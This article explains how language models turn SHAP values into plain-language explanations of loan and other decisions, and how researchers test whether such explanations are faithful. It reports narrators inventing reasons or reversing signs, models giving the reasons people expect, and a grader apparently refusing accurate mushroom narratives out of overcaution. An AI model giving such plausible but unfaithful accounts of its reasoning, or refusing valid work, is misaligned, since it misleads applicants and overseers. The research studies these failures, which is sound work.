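# Plain-language explanations of AI results: how they are generated, whether they are faithful, and whether they can be consistent across developers

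## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a result in plain language?

A plain-language explanation describes in ordinary words why an AI system gave a particular result, such as why it refused a loan, ranked a job applicant low or marked a student as likely to fail. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that develops methods for showing how AI systems reach their results. Many of those methods produce numbers or charts that only specialists can read, so developers now also use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write explanations in sentences. An explanation may read well and still not match what the system did, and two developers' systems may give different reasons for the same result.

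### A refused loan

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example of a plain-language explanation for a refused loan. An applicant asks for a loan repayable over 48 months, and a model puts the likelihood of credit risk at 70 per cent, which leads to a refusal. The applicant then receives a paragraph of reasons. According to the explanation, the length of the loan counted most heavily against the application, since approved applicants had asked for around 18 months on average. The second factor against it was a checking account balance between 0 and 200 Deutsche Mark, while the applicant's credit history counted in its favour. The applicant's record is real, one of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany, but the researchers trained the model and set the rule for refusal themselves.

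The paragraph depends on two programs. The first, which made the decision, is a model, meaning a program that computes an output from an input by a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Here the examples were old loan applications, and the output is the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk. The system refuses anyone for whom that probability exceeds 25 per cent. Each item of input, such as the loan's length or the account balance, is called a feature. The model used 17 features, after the researchers withheld sex, age and foreign-worker status. It is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

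The other program, which wrote the paragraph but had no part in the refusal, is a language model. It has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. A language model works on long lists of numbers to get from the words it receives to the words it produces. Researchers call each list an activation, and it represents the model's internal state at one point in its computation.

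The decision model passed the language model a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered the output. These numbers are SHAP values, which divide the output among the features using a rule from game theory. Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that an applicant cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, and that someone who cannot understand a refusal cannot contest it, even where the law grants a right to an explanation. A lender might add a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the application would have changed the result, such as a loan of 24 months instead of 48.

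### Four routes to a paragraph of reasons

The German applicant's paragraph came from a narrator, a language model that rewrites a numerical explanation as prose. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical narrator. It receives the name, value and SHAP value of each of the most influential features, and a line on what the model being explained predicts, and turns them into a few sentences.

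A lender could instead have a language model judge the application and give a self-explanation, meaning an explanation of its own answer. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model takes the role of a loan-risk analyst and receives the applicant's details. It is to write a short explanation and then rate the likelihood of default on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

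Many language models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A developer may show users a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, instead of the trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, users of the company's models never receive the raw trace, and a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries available on request.

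The remaining route starts from the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training favours text that allows a close reconstruction.

The type of model that made the decision limits which of these four can be used. A random forest produces no text and has no activations of this kind, so only a narrator can explain its refusals. If a language model made the decision, all four are possible in principle, because researchers have adapted attribution methods to the words of a text.

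Self-explanations and reasoning traces can look alike, but many can be told apart by whether they come before or after the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. Only text written before the answer can have contributed to it, though its position alone does not prove that it did. The loan-risk prompt above is a borderline case between a self-explanation and a reasoning trace, because the model must give its short explanation before its answer.

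*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes a language model that translates existing attributions from an "autonomous explainer", which must infer the important features without seeing any attributions. A chatbot that is given only the applicant's details and told that the application was refused is an autonomous explainer. Its paragraph might read exactly like the narrator's, but it would be a guess about another model, not based on any measurement.

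### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility and faithfulness, and much later work relies on its definitions. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other.

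Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant almost entirely because of the 48-month term, but the letter gives the low account balance as the reason and explains that savings are a cushion against missed payments. The letter is plausible because a loan officer would find nothing odd in it, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the main reason for the refusal. The applicant spends a year building up savings, applies again for 48 months, and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a similar case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there because it has legal consequences.

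If the lender instead mailed the applicant a printout of the whole random forest, with every question in every tree, the explanation would be completely faithful, but almost nobody could use it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Lenders that keep a complex model still have to trade faithfulness against ease of understanding. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without training.

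Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that may convince a patient even though a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Similarly, a letter refusing a loan could convince a first-time borrower but not a credit analyst.

Even an expert cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the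 system reached its answers.

Researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures, each of which rests on its own assumptions, as Sun explains. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have read an explanation predict the model's answers to similar cases better than people who have not. In the loan example, someone who had read the applicant's letter would expect the estimated risk to fall if the same person asked for 18 months. If the estimate stayed at 70 per cent, that would be evidence that the letter was unfaithful.

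Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model or region of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation that simplifies will fail on some inputs, so a critic can always find a counterexample. A lender's method might be faithful enough for ordinary applicants but unreliable for someone with an unusual combination of income and debt.

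### Where a narrated explanation can go wrong

Two steps separate the decision from the paragraph the applicant reads. First, a calculation turns the model's behaviour into SHAP values. Then a narrator turns those values into prose. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

The numbers may misdescribe the model. An attribution reduces a calculation with many interacting parts to one number per feature. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) calls it "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". Different methods make this reduction differently, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that they can produce conflicting explanations for the same model and case.

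Rudin shows that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate one of these models could closely match its predictions using a rule based on race. Anyone who treated the second model as an explanation would tell a defendant that the prediction was based on race, even though the original model did not use race as an input.

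The prose may misdescribe the numbers. A narrator can say a factor raised the risk when it lowered it, put the factors in the wrong order, misstate a value, or add a reason that no number supports. It can also misread the plus and minus signs, because their meaning depends on what the model predicts. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a refusal in which a credit score of 580 has a SHAP value of −0.35 and an annual income of $28,000 has −0.25. Negative values count against the applicant in that example, but positive values do in the German model, because it predicts bad credit risk. A narrator that confused the two conventions would write a fluent letter with every reason reversed.

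Software can catch many errors of this second kind. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative and compares them with the SHAP table. When everything matches, it reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". Zytek and colleagues also define a narrative's accuracy by how well it matches the original numerical explanation. A letter could pass both checks and still give the applicant the wrong reason, because neither check tests whether the numbers correctly describe how the model reached its result.

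An explanation can mislead even when both steps are sound. For example, a lender's model may use an internal loan grade that already reflects past defaults. An explanation that lists the grade but omits the defaults can then be, as Pratama and Tseng put it, "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

The other routes can fail in different ways. A self-explanation has no accompanying table of numbers, so a checker can compare it only with the model's behaviour or internal states. A reasoning summary again involves two steps, since the trace may omit what influenced the answer and the summary may omit part of the trace.

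### Three meanings of "consistent"

Applicants, lenders and regulators may all want explanations to be consistent and mean different things by it.

Repeatability means that a system explains the same case the same way each time. The system lacks it if the applicant asks for the reasons twice and the first letter gives the length of the loan as the main reason while the second gives the account balance, though neither the model nor the application has changed. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which developers can reduce, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did to keep variation between repeated calls small. Usage differs between authors. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reserves "repeatability" for runs of an identical prompt and uses "reproducibility" for consistency across reformulations of the same question. Neither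 repeatability nor reproducibility implies faithfulness. Pratama and Tseng write that "determinism is not fidelity", since a system with no randomness can still give the same wrong reasons every time.

Explanations from different developers' systems agree when they give the same reasons for the same result on the same case. Suppose a loan applicant submits identical papers to two lenders, and both refuse. If one letter gives the length of the loan as the reason and the other gives the account balance, the explanations do not agree. Agreement can also be partial. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures separately whether two models' explanations include the same features and whether the shared features appear in the same order.

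Whether disagreement between explanations is a fault depends on the models being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Rudin's imitation model gives reason to doubt the assumption, because it matches another model's predictions while using different features. The two lenders' models agree on one applicant but may disagree on others, in which case even this assumption wouldn't require their explanations to match. Both letters could therefore be faithful, and someone would then have to change one of the models or falsify one of the letters to make them agree.

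Explanations from different developers are comparable if they have the same form and have passed the same tests, even if they give different reasons. If a regulator required both lenders to list their main reasons in order of weight, state what change would have reversed the refusal, and pass the same test of faithfulness, the letters would still name different reasons, but the applicant could compare them and would know that both systems had met the same standard. Without a common form, the letters are hard to compare. In the credit-risk examples in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), one narrator only lists features that increase or decrease "the predicted value", while another tells a short story about how the model seems to have weighed a large loan request against other factors. An applicant with one letter of each kind could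 not easily tell whether the lenders had different reasons or only different styles.

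## How does a language model turn numerical explanations into readable prose?

### What a SHAP value measures

The language model works from a table of SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered another model's prediction. For example, a hypothetical loan model uses an applicant's income and debt to estimate the probability of repayment. It estimates 0.60 without any details of the applicant, 0.45 given income alone, 0.50 given debt alone, and 0.30 given both. Together, the two inputs lower the estimate by 0.30, and the SHAP values divide that fall between them.

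The size of each share depends on which feature comes first. Income lowers the estimate by 0.15 if the model receives it first, but by 0.20 if the model already has debt. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income gets −0.175. Debt lowers the estimate by 0.10 when it comes first and by 0.15 when it comes second, so it gets −0.125. The two values add up to the total fall of 0.30.

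The general formula does the same for any number of features n. If v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set S, then the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is one half for both sets in the loan example. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, set out the formula together with a property that suits it to prose: the baseline plus all the SHAP values equals the model's output. Here, 0.60 − 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.30.

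The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. For the German loan model with 17 features, each feature has 65,536 sets to consider, so software relies on shortcuts that use the structure of decision trees. Most models also cannot run with features missing, so the software has to fill them in, and different ways of doing so give different SHAP values.

### From the table to the letter

Suppose the applicant earns €22,000 a year and owes €15,000. A narrator might write:

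> The model estimated a 30 per cent chance that you would repay this loan. Without your details, its estimate would have been 60 per cent. Your annual income of €22,000 lowered the estimate by 17.5 percentage points, and your existing debts of €15,000 lowered it by another 12.5 points.

It might also write:

> The model estimated a 30 per cent chance that you would repay this loan. Your annual income of €22,000 lowered the estimate most, because people in insecure jobs often miss payments. Your existing debts of €15,000 raised it, because they show that other lenders have trusted you.

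The second letter reads as smoothly as the first. Its sentence about income names the right feature, in the right place and with the right direction, but the cause it gives is made up, because the table contains nothing about job security. Its sentence about debt has the wrong sign and gives a reason for it. An applicant with the figures could catch the wrong sign by adding them up, since 60 − 17.5 + 12.5 is 55, not 30. The second letter leaves those figures out.

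### XAIstories and its readers

Early work on narrators focused on whether people liked the explanations. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presented XAIstories, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the narrator. In the version for tabular data, called SHAPstories, GPT-4 received a description of the data, a short account of how SHAP works, the model's prediction, whether that prediction was correct, and a table of feature values and SHAP values. Its instructions were to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest SHAP values.

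The other version, CFstories, started from counterfactual explanations of an image classifier. Software divided a photograph into labelled parts, blurred each part in turn and recorded whether the classifier's answer changed. In one photograph the classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the answer. GPT-4 was given that result and a written description of the picture, and wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. This resemblance is GPT-4's guess, since the blurring test shows only that the cloud affected the answer.

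Readers responded well to both versions. For CFstories, 82 people first wrote their own explanations of the classifier's mistakes and then read GPT-4's, and 75.4 per cent found GPT-4's at least as convincing. The figure was still 66.8 per cent when GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, which suggests that much of the appeal did not depend on any measurement of the classifier. For SHAPstories, 66 people without data science training found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8 per cent. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, which one called "postulating beyond the facts".

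Martens and colleagues also tested how well 68 people understood a set of credit decisions. After reading a story, 83.8 per cent chose the right one-sentence summary of the decision, against 33.8 per cent after seeing a SHAP chart. Participants also did better with stories on a question about how changes in two features would affect the decision, with 64.7 per cent answering correctly against 48.5 per cent with charts. The gap on a third question was small enough to be due to chance.

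None of these surveys measured how often the stories misreported the data, but a loan story printed in the paper as an example does misreport it. According to the data, the applicant was an unemployed 27-year-old who rented his home and wanted 750 Deutsche Mark for education. In the story, he lives in his own house, and his savings of less than 100 Deutsche Mark are "significant".

### Explingo's narrator and grader

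Explingo, from December 2024, extended this design by using example texts to control the narrator's style and a second language model to grade what the narrator writes.

The prompt for the narrator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, contains the features, their SHAP values, and a line on the format of the explanation, which allows the same prompt to be used for other kinds of explanation. In one example, the features are a living area of 2,090 square feet, with a SHAP value of 16,382.07, and a second floor of 983 square feet, with a value of 16,216.99. The prompt also states that the model predicts house prices, so the narrator can interpret the SHAP values as amounts of money. The narrator then writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor by about $16,200.

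Without examples to imitate, GPT-4o reported contributions in phrases such as "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". An Explingo user therefore writes about three to five narratives in their preferred style, and the prompt includes some of them. Explingo can also create more examples by generating narratives, grading them and keeping those with full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 out of 4 for conciseness.

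The grader is also GPT-4o, with a separate prompt for each of three scores:

- Accuracy is 1 if everything in the narrative matches the SHAP explanation and 0 if anything does not. A narrative may omit features and still be accurate.
- Completeness is 2 if the narrative gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it names every feature but omits some values or directions, and 0 if it leaves out a feature.
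- Fluency, from 0 to 4, is how closely the style matches up to five of the hand-written examples.

Explingo scores conciseness with a formula. The user sets a maximum number of words per feature. A narrative within the limit scores 4, one at least twice the limit scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. With two features and a limit of 15 words each, 30 words would score 4, 45 words 2, and 60 words 0. Explingo rescales all four scores to a maximum of 4 and adds them up.

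Zytek and colleagues tried 13 versions of the prompt on 169 explanations of predictions about house prices, students, mushrooms and PDF files. Three of the versions show the trade-off they found:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One hand-written, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
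| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |

Examples made the prose shorter and closer to the style the user wanted, but they also introduced errors. One likely reason is that the narrator can imitate mistakes in hand-written examples. Generated examples had already passed the grader, but the same grader also scored the results, which makes the generated examples' advantage harder to interpret.

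The grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives for accuracy and 48 of 50 for completeness. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on those same narratives until agreement reached at least 95 per cent, so agreement would probably be lower on new narratives. One set of PDF narratives scored zero for accuracy. The hand-written examples for that set used phrases such as "the larger file size". The grader had no information about typical file sizes and may have counted every such comparison as an error. One set of mushroom narratives scored 1.76 out of 4 for accuracy, partly because the grader rejected sentences that matched the SHAP values. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overcautious about poisonous mushrooms.

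A smaller narrator, Mistral-7B, imitated the examples well, scoring 3.91 for fluency, but it scored only 0.98 for accuracy because it often misinterpreted the input. Explingo can withhold any narrative below a chosen score and show the user a chart instead, but this protects readers only as far as the grader's scores are correct. The grader also has no category for statements that are true but misleading. The same team had proposed such a category in earlier work but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently.

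### Recovering the numbers from the prose

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposed a more detailed check than Explingo's accuracy grade, which does not show which claim in a narrative is wrong. A second language model reads the finished narrative without seeing the SHAP table. For each feature, it extracts the rank the narrative implies, the direction of the effect, the feature's value if the narrative gives one, and any reason the narrator added. Ordinary code then compares the rank, direction and value with the table and calculates the share that match.

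In the flawed letter above, the order of the features and both values are right, so rank agreement and value agreement are both 1. One of the two directions is wrong, so sign agreement is 0.5. If the letter had instead named debt as the main factor, rank agreement would be 0, because both features would be in the wrong place.

In a small validation, the check flagged all 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from deliberately scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by the researchers, 7 of which contained real errors or ambiguous wording. Four language models then narrated 60 predictions each, in several runs. Their sign agreement was always above 0.96. Their rank agreement ranged from 0.82 for Meta's Llama 3 to as high as 0.975 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for the researchers' own narratives. When a brief prompt replaced the detailed instructions, GPT-4o's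 rank agreement fell from 0.925 to 0.796.

In a further experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs and the order of importance in each table before giving it to the narrator. A narrator that followed the altered table would contradict almost every sign in the original. But 15 to 31 per cent of the signs in the narratives matched the original, depending on the narrator. The language models had replaced signs that made little sense with ones that did. In the student data, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had failed before, where the altered table implied that past failures improved the chance of passing.

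Real models sometimes learn strange rules from quirks in their data, and a SHAP table can reveal them. A narrator that replaces the table's sign with a more sensible one hides the strange rule from the people who most need to know about it. However, the altered tables were artificial, and sign errors were rare with genuine ones.

The reasons that narrators add are harder to check than signs. A narrator describing a football match might write that a team's many fouls counted against it because people dislike aggressive play. The SHAP table can confirm the effect of the fouls but not the reason for it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But perplexity gave no consistent signal in the narratives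 written from reversed tables, probably because the narrators made odd reasons sound natural.

### What affects the prose most

These studies from 2023 and 2024 showed that language models could put SHAP values into prose, but did not compare the influence of each step in the process. Lukassen and colleagues made that comparison using forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. They collected 660 explanations, varying the forecasting model, the explanation method, the language model that wrote the explanation and the prompt. The explanation method was SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the case in question) or none. The explanations were written by GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

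The table gives the share of the variation in scores that each choice accounts for (omega squared). The row for forecasting models covers the three machine-learning models in the study.

| Choice | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Prompt | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Forecasting model | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
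| Explanation method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The choice of narrator, the language model that writes the explanation, had the largest effect on every criterion. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. By this measure, a lender would change its letters more by switching narrators, with the same decision model and SHAP values, than by switching from SHAP to LIME.

Part of the gap between narrators may come from the judges. Language models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family. DeepSeek-R1 was both a narrator and a judge, and the other judge was from the same family as GPT-4o, while Llama-3-8B was related to neither. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Llama-3-8B is also by far the smallest of the three narrators, so some of its deficit is probably real.

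Explanations based on SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, barely higher than the 4.24 for explanations written without any attributions. Without attributions, the narrator had only the forecast, the input values and some figures on the model's past errors, so it had to guess what had driven the forecast. The judges could not penalise this guesswork, because they were told to assess accuracy only on the information the narrator had received and to ignore anything missing. A high score therefore meant that the text did not misquote its inputs, but it was not evidence that the stated reasons were those of the forecasting model.

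The highest-scoring approach had the narrator write seven drafts and merge them. It scored 4.44, but a plain instruction scored 4.35 at about a seventh of the cost. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes explanations worse, since that prompt scored 4.17 without examples. But that score comes only from the two lower-scoring narrators, and it is slightly above their average of about 4.1 across all prompts. They did not use the prompt with DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring narrator, because it reasons step by step anyway. When the judges ranked the prompts instead of scoring them, they placed the step-by-step prompt slightly ahead of the plain instruction.

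The study also included SARIMAX, a traditional statistical model whose coefficients an expert can read directly. Its explanations still scored lowest among those written without attributions, at 4.10, compared with 4.39 for the best machine-learning model. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have seen more text about feature importance than about statistical coefficients. This can explain only part of the gap, because the language models weren't given feature importances for the other models in this comparison either. The long statistical summary in the SARIMAX prompt may also have made the explanations more technical.

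All the forecasts covered three weeks in one household, and no people read the explanations. The models that wrote the explanations date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is already out of date. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a later experiment on energy forecasts, found that narratives can score highly without being useful in practice.

### Stories instead of lists

A language model can report every number correctly and still produce only a list. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* argues that readers can learn from a list what influenced a prediction but have to work out for themselves how the influences fit together. It recommends narratives with explicit causes and effects, fluent sentences, varied vocabulary, and a beginning, middle and end.

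The paper proposes seven automatic measures of these qualities. One measures how much perplexity rises when the sentences are shuffled. The rise should be larger if each sentence builds on the one before. In one credit example, shuffling raised perplexity by 52 per cent for the narrative (from 15.10 to 22.89) and by 40 per cent for a list of the same features (from 4.65 to 6.49). Standard measures of vocabulary and connecting words are simpler, but they can easily give empty text a high score. A paragraph of phrases such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction" matched or beat the narrative on most of them.

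Across six datasets, the new measures distinguished stories from filled-in templates more reliably than the standard measures did. XAIstories, which already prompted the model for a story, ranked highest, and adding the paper's rules to its prompt made little difference.

None of the seven measures compares the prose with the SHAP values, and the paper's own examples show why that comparison is still necessary. Several narrators, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, explained why a model had rated a 22-year-old woman a good credit risk. Positive SHAP values pushed towards bad risk. The size of the loan had +0.13, while her age (−0.12), her rented home (−0.04), the loan's duration (−0.03) and her sex (−0.03) all pushed towards good risk. Their accounts differed:

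- A version of Explingo without example texts wrote that her youth, her rented home, the duration and her sex had all raised the risk. All four directions are wrong.
- A version of Explingo that followed the storytelling rules had age and sex right but reversed the home and the duration. It ended by describing a high-risk classification, although the model had rated her a good risk.
- XAIstories suggested that the large loan might "signal confidence in repayment ability", which turns the one factor against her into a point in her favour.

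Across the credit cases, the second of these narrators had the highest score on the sentence-shuffling measure. The errors also resemble those that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provoked with altered tables, although the SHAP values here were genuine. Many people would expect youth and renting to count against a borrower, and the first narrator wrote that they did. A single case cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that narrators are least reliable where a model departs from common sense.

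### Why a letter that passes every check can be unfaithful

Suppose a narrator avoids all these errors. Its letter gives the right features in the right order, with the right signs and values, and adds no reasons of its own. The letter then matches the SHAP table, but the same table can come from models that work differently. A second lender's model could respond to the applicant with €22,000 in income and €15,000 in debt like this:

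| Information the model has | First lender's estimate | Second lender's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the second lender, income lowers the estimate by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, an average of 0.175. Debt has no effect if it comes first and lowers the estimate by 0.25 if it comes second, an average of 0.125. Both lenders therefore have the same SHAP values, and an accurate narrator would write the same letter for both, telling the applicant that the debt lowered the estimate by 12.5 points. The letter would not mention that the debt lowers the estimate by itself at the first lender but only in combination with the low income at the second.

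The checks also don't detect features missing from the table the narrator receives. Explingo gives its narrator only the most influential features, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave theirs four. If the German loan model's narrator received four of the model's 17 features, its letter could get a full score for completeness while omitting the other 13, even if their combined effect was larger than that of any feature it named.

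Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the SHAP table is correct. Without that assumption, an evaluator would have to test the decision model itself, for example by removing the debt from the application and checking whether each lender's estimate changes as the letter implies.

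## How accurately do language models explain their own answers?

A lender could replace the decision model and the narrator with a single language model that judges an application and gives its own reasons. Suppose this model refuses the applicant who earns €22,000 and owes €15,000, and writes that the income was too low. The lender has no SHAP table to check that explanation against, and asking the model whether it is true would only produce another self-explanation.

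Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that language models explain their own answers accurately. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and that process gives it no separate information about how it reached the answer. It also tends to agree with the people it is talking to, so it may give the reason they expect. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

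### Substitutes for the real reasons

Nobody has a true record of a model's reasons, so every test of self-explanations has to measure something observable instead. Sun reviews several such tests. One inserts a word into the input. If adding "urgent" to a loan application turned a refusal into an approval, a faithful explanation of the approval should mention that word. Another uses feature attribution to check whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. Sun says it remains unclear whether such tests measure faithfulness or only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

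Researchers have also planted hints in questions to see whether models' explanations mention using them, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that recent models follow such hints too rarely for the test to reveal much. They propose a test that does not depend on tricking the model.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Their study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measures how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to similar cases. The test has four steps:

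1. The model under test reads a case, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol. It gives a yes-or-no answer on heart disease and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, reads the first case, the answer and the new case, and predicts how the model under test will answer the new case. It then makes another prediction with the explanation in view.
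4. The model under test answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, they close 0.08 of the 0.30 gap to perfect prediction, so NSG is 0.27. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. Because the formula divides the gain by the room for improvement, a rise of only two percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.92, scores 0.20.

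The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives NSG scores of 11 to 37 per cent.

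How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor without explanations, gained 11.9 points from them, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, gained 4.8. Explanations helped partly because the predictors tended to predict a change of answer too often without them. When the model under test kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 20.4 per cent with them. The study did not test people as predictors, so it does not show how much explanations would help a loan applicant or a doctor.

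### Comparing developers

The table shows the ten models for which the study reports both NSG and the share of "highly misleading" explanations. An explanation is "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. All figures are percentages.

| Developer | Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
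| Alibaba | Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Google | Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
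| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about six points higher on NSG than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the margins of error do not overlap. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not in the table, scored 33.8 per cent, so the two Anthropic models differed by almost as much as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had the highest score, 36.5 per cent.

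NSG can also exaggerate differences between models. With explanations, predictors were right about GPT-5.2 in 82.1 per cent of cases and about Claude Opus 4.5 in 81.4 per cent. Most of the gap in NSG arises because Opus was easier to predict without any explanation, so its explanations had less room to improve the predictions. Accuracy with explanations is a better measure of how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model, and on that measure the two are almost equal.

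Explanation scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

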